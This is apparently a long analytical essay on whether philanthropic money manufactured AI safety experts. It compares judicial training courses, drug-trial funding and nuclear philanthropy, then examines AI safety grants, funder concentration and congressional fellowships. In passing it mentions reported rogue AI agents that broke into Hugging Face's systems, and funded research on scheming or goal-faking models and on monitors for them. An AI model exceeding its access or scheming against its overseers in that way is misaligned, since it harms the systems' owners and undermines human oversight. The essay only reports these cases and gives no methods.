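Sixteen points is a large effect for a two-week course. Some details also suggest that the teaching itself mattered. Prison sentences increased by about 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs, but the increase for drug crimes was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A former director of the course said that Friedman always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs. Robert Carter, a judge who called himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, still said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefits.

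In most versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to shift against the agencies before they attended, so some may have attended because their views were already changing. Small changes to the method remove this earlier shift, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out that explanation. The main results on language and agencies also don't hold if busier courts and years count for more, instead of each judge's year counting equally.

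The claims also became more modest over time. In 2017 Ash and colleagues reported that the training predicted some decisions better than a judge's political party did. In 2022 they still listed more conservative rulings in economics cases and laxer antitrust enforcement among their main findings, but neither appears in their 2026 abstract. The antitrust estimates rested on about 100 cases in the main sample and were mostly indistinguishable from zero. These estimates matter because Manne had used antitrust to raise money from corporations. He wrote to 11 and each gave $10,000, but nobody has shown that they got what they hoped for.

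According to another estimate in the 2024 manuscript, the course could explain 10 percent of the growth in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. This comes from multiplying the 5-point effect in the table by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the range for the 5-point effect includes zero, so the course may explain none of the rise.

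Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that donors can pay to change how experienced professionals decide, without choosing them or paying their salaries. That makes it more plausible that donor money created AI risk experts as well. For example, a congressional aide who takes a donor-funded course on AI might change their opinions.

The size of the effect on judges probably doesn't apply to AI safety fellowships. The judges already had life tenure when they arrived, whereas organisers choose fellows from among applicants. Fellows who finish a programme more worried than their peers may have started it that way. Fellows who are already worried have less room to change their views than the judges had, but those who hope for a job funded by the same donors have an incentive to agree, which the judges did not have. Separating these effects would require a comparison group like Manne's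 waiting list, or a lottery among equally good applicants.

A change in rulings doesn't show that the judges were misled, either. Everything Manne's lecturers taught was within mainstream economics, and Baye and Wright found in 2011 that parties were less likely to appeal against trained judges' antitrust decisions. But later judges didn't cite the trained judges' opinions any more often, and the trained judges didn't use more statistical language than before. They had learned some economic concepts but hadn't quite become experts.

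### How the Olin Foundation built a field

The courses were part of a longer effort, which the political scientist Steven Teles described in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). In his summary of the book for Crooked Timber (2009), Henry Farrell distinguished two strategies. Manne built up George Mason University's law school as an explicitly libertarian institution, while rich donors, especially the John M. Olin Foundation, supported law and economics programmes at many schools, including Berkeley's, which was not conservative.

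The foundations wanted intellectual influence and saw the field as a critique of state intervention and "a device for gaining a foothold in the world of elite law schools", in Teles's words, quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). They got the foothold but not lasting control over how people used it. Teles noted that many of the field's most prestigious members were quite liberal. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, added that moderate liberals had come to dominate the field and that it had become more mathematical, neither of which would have pleased Olin.

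Teles had no comparison group and was cautious about claiming cause. Olin also funded one- or two-year posts at law schools for conservatives and moderates who wanted to become professors. Teles thought it was too early to tell whether these fellowships had worked, and very difficult to separate their effect from changes in legal culture and in law schools' willingness to hire conservatives. Readers of his book drew different conclusions about how much the academic money mattered. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review, ranked academic law and economics as less important to the movement than conservative law firms and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, stressed Teles's finding that voters or interest groups who want legal change also need trained advocates and judges.

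Of these cases, Olin's grants most resemble AI safety philanthropy, because the foundation had a firm worldview and no product to sell. The grants suggest that a donor can make a field respectable at elite universities and its scholars may still reach conclusions the donor dislikes. But law and economics could draw on academic economics, a large discipline in which most people didn't depend on Olin. Machine learning might provide a similar base for technical work on AI safety. Forecasts of catastrophe have no comparable parent discipline, so a donor's early choices could influence them for longer.

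### Drug trials and who pays for them

Medicine has far more data. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, researchers typically collect the trials in one area, sort them by funding source and compare the outcomes. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence, covered 75 such comparisons and more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. So if 60 of 100 independent studies found a treatment effective, we would expect about 76 of 100 industry-funded ones to do so.

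Lundh and colleagues found that industry trials did about as well as others on most standard safeguards against bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* shows the same pattern in reviews about artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had a high risk of bias, as did 20 of the 23 without industry funding. Yet three of the four industry-funded reviews had favourable results, compared with one of the other 23. Four reviews are too few to show the size of the effect, but poor methods clearly don't explain the difference between these two groups.

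Even when its trials are well run, a company may get favorable results by testing its drug against a placebo or too low a dose of a competitor's drug, or by leaving unfavorable results unpublished. It may also support researchers whose usual methods suit it, as in industrial selection. But companies may also pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, in which case their trials would succeed more often even without any bias. Comparing trials by funder can't show how much each of these contributes.

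*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* compares industry-sponsored and independent economic evaluations of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. None of the 54 sponsored evaluations reached an unfavourable or neutral conclusion, while 13 of the 35 independent ones did. Nearly all of the gap came from evaluations of statins for people who did not yet have cardiovascular disease, where 11 of 19 independent evaluations were unfavourable or neutral. For people who already had the disease, only 2 of 16 were, and the difference between sponsored and independent evaluations was not statistically significant. Sponsored evaluations therefore differed most from independent ones where the independent ones disagreed among themselves. If the same is true of AI, funding should affect forecasts of catastrophe more than repeatable measurements of current systems.

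Sponsors may also influence researchers' conclusions more than their measurements. In animal experiments, independent studies found larger benefits from statins than industry-funded ones did, the reverse of the usual pattern. Even so, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. That difference is near the limit of what could plausibly be due to chance.

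*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which can make the difference sound larger than it is, because the first group was only about 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor. For critics of AI safety funding who cite medicine as a precedent, these figures support the claim of a moderate tilt but not the idea that sponsors invent whole bodies of opinion.

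Unlike a drug company, a foundation that funds AI safety usually doesn't earn money from a favourable finding. A sincere donor should welcome evidence that the danger is smaller than feared, because the money could then go elsewhere. But a donor who has long been convinced of the danger may mistake doubt for carelessness. The medical studies measure the effects of commercial sponsorship, so they don't show how strong this bias from conviction is. They apply more directly to AI companies that pay for research on their own products.

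Medicine also has many independent trials of the same drugs, which makes the comparison possible. To repeat it for AI risk, someone would have to collect studies of one narrow question, such as how often a model deceives its users in tests, and have the results classified by people who didn't know the funders. Even this wouldn't work well for forecasts of extinction, because there would be few independent forecasts to compare with the funded ones.

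### When a main donor leaves

If a body of experts depends on donors to exist, it should struggle when a main donor leaves. The MacArthur Foundation began supporting work on nuclear security in the 1980s. According to the foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, it gave the field just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020. It decided at the end of 2020 to stop, and set aside another $30 million for a final round of funding. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave nuclear issues about $47 million a year. MacArthur had supplied about $15 million of that, nearly a third.

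Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" while appealing to other donors to step in. But she expected a gap of only $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year. The field had already survived the departure of another donor, the Hewlett Foundation, which made its last nuclear grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

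MacArthur's exit appears to have strained the nuclear field rather than caused it to collapse. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews conducted between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten organisations that MacArthur considered the backbone of the field had found some replacement money. Most were anxious but hopeful, while a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the exit disruptive, but John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was "very stable".

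A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The field's leaders, meanwhile, had stayed the same for decades. This would make sense if donors mainly pay for newcomers' jobs and established experts can keep their reputations without donor money. In AI safety, too, losing a large donor might affect who becomes an expert in ten years more than who is one now.

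A few people's impressions are weak evidence for that. The evaluators didn't count departures or changes of opinion, they had no comparison group, and their interviews ended in the year the programme did. MacArthur's decision also followed a review that found no "clear line of sight" from the programme to its longer-term goals, so some grantees might have struggled anyway. The end of the FTX Future Fund would be a better test, because FTX collapsed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grantees' work.

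MacArthur's final grants also included a direct attempt to change expert opinion. The foundation gave five grantees $4.3 million to challenge prevailing ideas about deterrence, the theory that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack. Grantees and other experts told the foundation's evaluators that the theory had not fundamentally changed, while US policy was moving towards building more weapons. The grantees did bring new people into the debate, and two years is a short time to change a theory. Still, a leading donor that explicitly set out to change experts' ideas did not get quick results in an established field whose members had other sources of support and governments that disagreed.

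AI safety is a younger field, and donors and sponsors may find it easier to influence. Specialists in arms control treaties have few commercial employers to turn to, while AI companies compete for people who understand how models behave. If Coefficient Giving stopped its grants, many technical researchers could probably keep working on AI risk at those companies. Policy analysts and people just starting out would find it harder to replace the money.

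## What the grant records show about AI safety money

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and the next year Open Philanthropy started a grant programme on AI risk. By 2023 the programme had given $330 million, an average of about $41 million a year over eight years, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The grants paid for courses, conferences, fellowships and academic research, and helped sustain institutes that had worked on AI risk since the early 2000s.

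The sums have grown much faster since then. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the programme had given in all the years to 2023.

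If these categories roughly match, about four-fifths of the money ($1.5 billion of $1.85 billion) dates from 2024 or later. AI risk had already become front-page news in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, resigned from Google over his concerns and hundreds of professors signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The later money can't have created the experts who spoke out that year. Critics who think donors did create them have to show that a few hundred million dollars from Open Philanthropy, plus smaller sums from others, was enough.

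The recent totals also include grants that Coefficient will pay out over several years, so actual spending has risen less steeply. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including more than $150 million already committed to biosecurity. The $1 billion for AI is consistent with these figures only if some of it will be paid after 2026 or one of the figures is imprecise.

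### The largest grants

The table lists some of the biggest grants from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | Support for what was then a non-profit laboratory |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million over five years | January 2019 | Starting a think tank on technology and national security |
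| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | November 2025 | Research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users, and on models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | 2026 | Expanding its research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | 2026 | Data and tests that track AI progress, and new work on the economics of AI |
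| Resolution | $160 million | 2026 | A new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend |

The two earliest grants, to OpenAI and CSET, show how loosely the label "AI safety" can be applied. OpenAI now sells AI to the public, and CSET studies national security rather than extinction. If both grants are part of the $330 million, they account for about a quarter of it, so it is inaccurate to describe the whole sum as money for warnings of doom.

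The OpenAI grant has also divided people inside the movement. Campos and Schiff explain that some think it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they fear. Others, including Moskovitz, reply that without the $30 million OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, and the donors would have had less say in how it worked. Any expert who took a grant could make the same argument. It is convincing for experts whom several employers or donors wanted, but much less so for a young researcher with one offer.

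Coefficient recently gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so he doesn't owe his reputation to the donor. But the institute is meant to encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and if it succeeds, some of them will have changed subject because of the money. The grant would then have created experts in one of the senses critics have in mind, although they would already be accomplished mathematicians. Mathematical ability, even at the level of a Fields Medal, is not evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

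The foundation openly wants to start new organisations. Its Project Tailwind looks for founders, and Coefficient thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. These employees already earn good salaries and know the subject, so a grant wouldn't have to pay for their training. It would move them out of the companies, and they may then find it easier to speak in public.

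Other money pays directly for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that advocates have now turned to social media. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid to make with another creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. This is the clearest case of amplification in the records, because the campaigners and their message were the same and only the paid access to an audience differed. However, view counts don't show whether anyone changed their opinion, and viewers may trust the presenter rather than any expert.

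### How much comes from one donor

An informal August 2026 tally of funders allows a rough estimate of Coefficient's share. The figures come from public announcements and some guesswork, especially for the smaller funds.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
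| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Smaller funds | about $19 million | about $43 million |
| Total | about $554 million | about $1,793 million |

The tally puts Coefficient's 2025 grants at $400 million, while the foundation itself reported $351 million. The $400 million is the sum of 226 published grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include some grants that have little to do with AI. It also leaves out any grants that Coefficient hasn't published. The $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but apparently not policy work, which Coefficient runs separately, so it probably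 omits some grants that pay for AI policy experts.

By the tally's figures, Coefficient gave $400 million of the $554 million granted in 2025, or 72 percent. Using the foundation's own figure, it gave $351 million of $505 million, or 70 percent. The tally also counts some dollars twice, because some funders give to others that pass the money on, but the amount is too small to matter much. If all the money given away by the regranting platform Manifund and one other small fund came from funders already in the table, the true total would be $538 million and Coefficient's share would be 74 percent.

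A more important limitation is that the table omits FLI, governments and the AI companies, which pay many safety researchers directly. If the companies employed 200 such researchers at a cost of $1 million each, including them would reduce Coefficient's share of all spending to 400 ÷ 754, or 53 percent. The criticism that the field has one paymaster is therefore more accurate for independent non-profits than for researchers at the AI companies.

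AI safety money was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had come from about 1.8 equally large funders. That number is forecast to rise to about 2.7 in 2026, when Coefficient's share should fall to 56 percent even though its giving more than doubles. Economists often use this measure, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. The forecast is shaky, partly because the $350 million for Longview, for example, comes from doubling the growth of a running total on its website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year.

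More donors would make experts' views more independent only if the donors differed in whom they chose to fund. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which not every safety donor would support. But the people who advise the donors overlap. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026, expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. It combines donors' preferences using the same method as Tallinn's fund, and Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied part of its initial money. One of its evaluators, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he had already taken part in Tallinn's process four times. Donors on the platform can bring their own evaluators or fund organisations directly. If most of them rely on the recommended evaluators, though, the number of separate judgements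 about whom to fund may grow more slowly than the number of donors.

The concentration of funding doesn't by itself show that the main donor picked people for being alarmed. Campos and Schiff describe a change around 2015 and 2016, when influence passed from Yudkowsky's institute to a group around Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano. The newcomers were less pessimistic, expecting AI to improve gradually and believing the technical problems could be solved. Open Philanthropy's money spread their outlook, but it also went to the more pessimistic institutes. If the donor was selecting for a view, it was mainly that AI risk is serious and that researchers can reduce it, often by working closely with AI companies. That would still exclude people who think the risk is negligible, but it is different from paying people to predict catastrophe.

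### Money that depends on AI companies

Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India estimated his and Tuna's stake at $500 million in November 2025, and reported that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said they did so to put any large profit into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

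The move means that they can't grow personally richer if Anthropic does well, though a higher share price would still give them more to donate. They had about $11 billion in personal assets and about $10 billion more in their foundation, so the $500 million stake was a little over 2 percent of what they could give. They therefore have little financial reason to favour Anthropic, though they may feel some sympathy for a company they backed early.

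The awkwardness is clearest in the investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. So a grantee of Anthropic's early investors helped investigate Anthropic's main rival. Nobody has identified a finding that this distorted, and it would have been worse if OpenAI had paid the investigators itself. TNW reported that Berger told Semafor "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff.

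The companies also give some grants together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund had just over $10 million in all, less than 3 percent of what Coefficient committed in 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, got a grant to measure how far language models' safety lags behind attackers' abilities. Apollo Research got one to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users. Other grants went to universities such as Caltech, Toronto and Morgan State.

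The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, then took over. This matters because the grantees test the kind of product the companies sell. But about half a million dollars per project is too little to create a class of experts, and the companies influence the field far more by hiring people.

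Gifts from the companies' shareholders could soon exceed everything described so far. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges' value using the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Each founder held about 1.8 percent, or $6.8 billion, so each pledge came to roughly $5.4 billion and the seven to about $38 billion. Transformer called this nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its history. TNW later put Coefficient's lifetime giving at $7 billion, which makes the multiple closer to five.

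Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so these pledges can begin to turn into cash. He also reported that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in protest, pledged to donate his equity.

Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion and assumed that they would spend 10 percent a year. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts these assets at perhaps $400 billion but warns that the total could be much higher or lower, because it depends on the valuations of two volatile companies.

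Most of this money will presumably go to causes other than AI safety. If 5 percent of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.9 billion a year, almost twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If the shares lost half their value and donors spent 5 percent a year instead of 10, that share would be less than $500 million. TNW concluded that a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just when the case for checking them grew stronger.

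It is also unclear which views the new money would support. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review those claims. Transformer quoted a prediction that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If so, groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, would get little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

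Her accusation is hard to assess because Coefficient turns down many proposals, including some it thinks are good, and a refusal can have many reasons. Transformer also has an interest in the matter, since Coefficient is its main funder, as it discloses. Still, the worry is plausible, and it conflicts with the charge from the right. Shareholders of AI companies would probably favor experts who think that AI is dangerous and that companies like theirs can make it safe over the most alarmed experts.

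### What happened when FTX collapsed

The end of the FTX Future Fund is a cleaner test of dependence on donors than MacArthur's exit from nuclear security. The fund began in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund granted about $100 million to AI and other long-term causes before FTX failed in November. That total was more than twice Open Philanthropy's average annual spending on AI risk up to 2023.

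The fund's staff resigned within days, writing in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that there were "many committed grants" the fund would be unable to honour. Some organisations had already made plans that relied on those grants. Others had received their money and then faced demands to return it, because the bankruptcy estate could reclaim gifts that Bankman-Fried had made with customers' deposits.

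AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations working on AI risk, shows no wave of departures in the year after FTX collapsed. It lists 310 positions as ending in 2021, 315 in 2022 and 210 in 2023. If people had worked on AI risk only because FTX paid them, many should have left in 2023. New positions did fall, from 931 in 2021 to 717 in 2022 and 534 in 2023.

The fall in new positions is more likely to reflect a delay in volunteers entering recent jobs in the database than the effect of the collapse. Most of 2022 came before the collapse, and the Future Fund was handing out money that year. The database also has only 32 new positions for 2024. Its count of departures is no more reliable, because about two-thirds of the roughly 9,000 positions have no end date, either because the person still holds the job or because nobody recorded when it ended. So the database can't rule out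 moderate losses.

Estimates of the field's size point to growth over a longer period. In 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, advocacy and related work. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. These are educated guesses based on organisations' websites, staff lists and publications. The later count included more organisations, which exaggerates the growth, and some readers thought it missed people at the AI companies. Even so, these problems can't fully explain an increase from 400 to 1,100.

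But the same data can't show a temporary dip. Their compiler drew the growth curve by assigning each organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded, so a group that lost half its people in 2023 and rehired them by 2025 would show no change. Three of the 70 technical organisations listed had closed by 2025, but the list may be missing others because defunct groups are easy to overlook.

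Another difficulty is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. In early 2024, senior people discussing the field's needs said that many more people were working on AI safety. They attributed the increase partly to newcomers attracted by the subject's new prominence and partly to organisations moving staff over from other causes. Campos and Schiff add that Open Philanthropy rapidly expanded its grants for AI policy. The field clearly didn't need FTX in particular, but we can't tell from this episode how it would have fared without any large donor.

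A sharper test would compare researchers the Future Fund had paid by November 2022 with those it had approved but not yet paid. The timing of a payment has little to do with a researcher's ability or opinions. If far more of the unpaid group had left AI safety by 2024, that would be good evidence that grants kept people in the field. If the two groups were equally alarmed about AI by then, that would suggest the grants affected what people did more than what they believed.

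The AI safety field is small for something called an "industrial complex". In 2025 it had 1,100 people, a little over a third as many as OpenAI, which had about 3,000 employees. Funding has since grown, but tripling it won't triple the number of experts, because Coefficient is encouraging grantees to spend more on computing power and to offer higher salaries to compete for talent.

### Checking the maps of the network

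Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion is more defensible than its critics might expect, though the way she calculated it is doubtful. She explained the sum in a post on X, which is preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks. Two summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million. Neither included FLI's $665 million, so she added it to each and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

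The $665 million is a gift of cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, while the other sums are mostly grants that donors had made. Adding a gift to an institution's reserves to grants paid to researchers overstates how much had reached any expert. By the end of 2025, however, Open Philanthropy's original $330 million had grown to $849 million with another $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Other donors gave about $154 million in 2025 alone, which brings the total to about $1 billion without FLI. When David Sacks used the $1 billion figure in November 2025, it was about right as a measure of money committed, though much of the money was new and some had gone to OpenAI and CSET.

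Her count of organisations is less informative. She lists hundreds, while the 2025 head count included 119, averaging about nine people each. Roytburg noted that the map includes university laboratories, non-profits and blogs that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Someone who tried to catalogue the whole field in 2026 found many websites that an enthusiast had apparently set up and abandoned. The same names also appeared at several organisations, in some cases because a funder had become an adviser to groups it supported. A map that draws separate lines for the grant and the advisory role makes one relationship look like two.

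Weiss-Blatt infers from her map that this is a "top down" movement and not a grassroots one. She is largely right about the money, since a single foundation supplied about 70 percent of the philanthropic total. But a list of organisations can't show whether opinions also flow from the top.

The Stanford Review's October 2026 investigation makes more specific claims, which can be checked one at a time. Here is a sample.

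| Link claimed by The Stanford Review | What other records show |
|---|---|
| Coefficient is one of Redwood's largest donors | Correct. Coefficient has announced more than $70 million, after a grant of $36.6 million in 2025 |
| METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center | Correct. Campos and Schiff describe the centre incubating an auditing organisation |
| The FTX Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million before Page Hedley became a director there | Morris also names Longview as a recipient. The fund had closed more than a year before Hedley arrived |
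| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI | Half right. Tallinn pays for the fund, but he was one of several founders of FLI, along with the MIT professor Max Tegmark |

Bankman-Fried's 2022 grant to Longview is weak evidence about why Hedley helped with an open letter in 2026. The payment is credible, since Morris's *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity* includes Longview among the effective altruist organisations that had received $36.5 million from Bankman-Fried by the middle of 2022. But it shows only that Hedley had worked for an organisation that once took Bankman-Fried's money, which is also true of many people who disagree with him.

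Other links have nothing to do with money. The Stanford Review reports that Redwood's founder once dated Caroline Ellison, an executive convicted in the FTX case, and that Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the Hugging Face investigation, is married to Christiano. It also counts several people's EA Forum accounts as connections, although anyone can open one. These details show that many of the people involved know one another well, which is a reason to doubt that they formed their opinions independently, but not evidence that a donor told anybody what to think.

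The newspaper's best evidence of planning is how the resignation was publicised. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old. Within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted him, including one belonging to the chief lawyer of Encode AI, a non-profit that had helped organise the July letter. Coxon had clearly arranged the announcement in advance with the Journal, and probably with some allies, as people who resign in protest often do. The timing doesn't show who, if anyone, paid for it.

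A map of connections can mislead even if every link is correct, because in a small field almost everyone is connected to the main funder. In 2025 Coefficient made 226 of the 576 grants that four of the funders reported, or 39 percent. If an organisation receives three grants and each has a 39 percent chance of coming from Coefficient, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.61³, or 77 percent. Someone who has worked at two such organisations has a 95 percent chance of a connection to Coefficient through at least one of them. On these assumptions, we would expect nearly everyone with a long career in the field to appear on the map, whether Coefficient had chosen them for their views, for their ability or at random.

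A comparison group would show whether the links mean anything. The July letter provides one, since many laboratory employees signed it and many of their colleagues didn't. Suppose 30 percent of the signatories had once held a job or grant paid for by EA donors. If the same was true of 30 percent of non-signers in similar jobs, the money would not help explain who signed. If it was true of only 5 percent, funding would be associated with signing, and the next step would be to find out whether the funded signatories had worried about AI before their first payment.

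## Funded staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks

Most of the money described so far pays people to study AI or talk about it in public, but some of it pays people to work inside government. In a placement fellowship, a non-profit recruits someone with technical knowledge, pays their salary and helps them find a temporary post in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. A scientist with no policy experience can be advising a senator on AI within months, so if donors have manufactured experts anywhere, these fellowships are a likely place to find them.

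### How a placement fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs the programme that critics mention most. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and director, described how it places fellows in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. The fellows then talk to offices that might take them, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon then pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than a technology company would pay them.

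Horizon selects the pool of fellows, and each office chooses from it. The fellow and the office then agree on the fellow's duties. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that these would include "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Some ethics specialists want stricter limits. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where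 fellows come from. Neither accused a particular fellow of breaking an existing rule.

Horizon's own rules bar it from taking money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That would exclude a donor who asked for a particular bill, but not one who expected that people who understand AI would tend to share the donor's worries about it.

### What Politico found in 2023

Politico published its investigation in October 2023, when Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The last three each had a Horizon fellow, although Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security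 and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks. In all, Politico counted "more than a dozen" AI fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy.

Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. Zwetsloot's account is compatible with that. He had no non-profit of his own when he began, so Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. But both he and Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that Zwetsloot ran it independently. Levine added that the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows.

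Horizon also said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme was open to people who shared its interest in global catastrophes and in how technology will affect the distant future. It also wrote that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without thinking them likely, but people who consider the subject a waste of time would have been less inclined to apply. The early programme therefore probably selected for interest in the donor's topics, even if nobody asked applicants what they believed.

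Advertising can have a similar effect. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, where people already worried about AI would see it. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised the next round to students in general. How closely the fellows resemble the wider population of AI specialists depends on how many came through each route, which the advertisements don't show.

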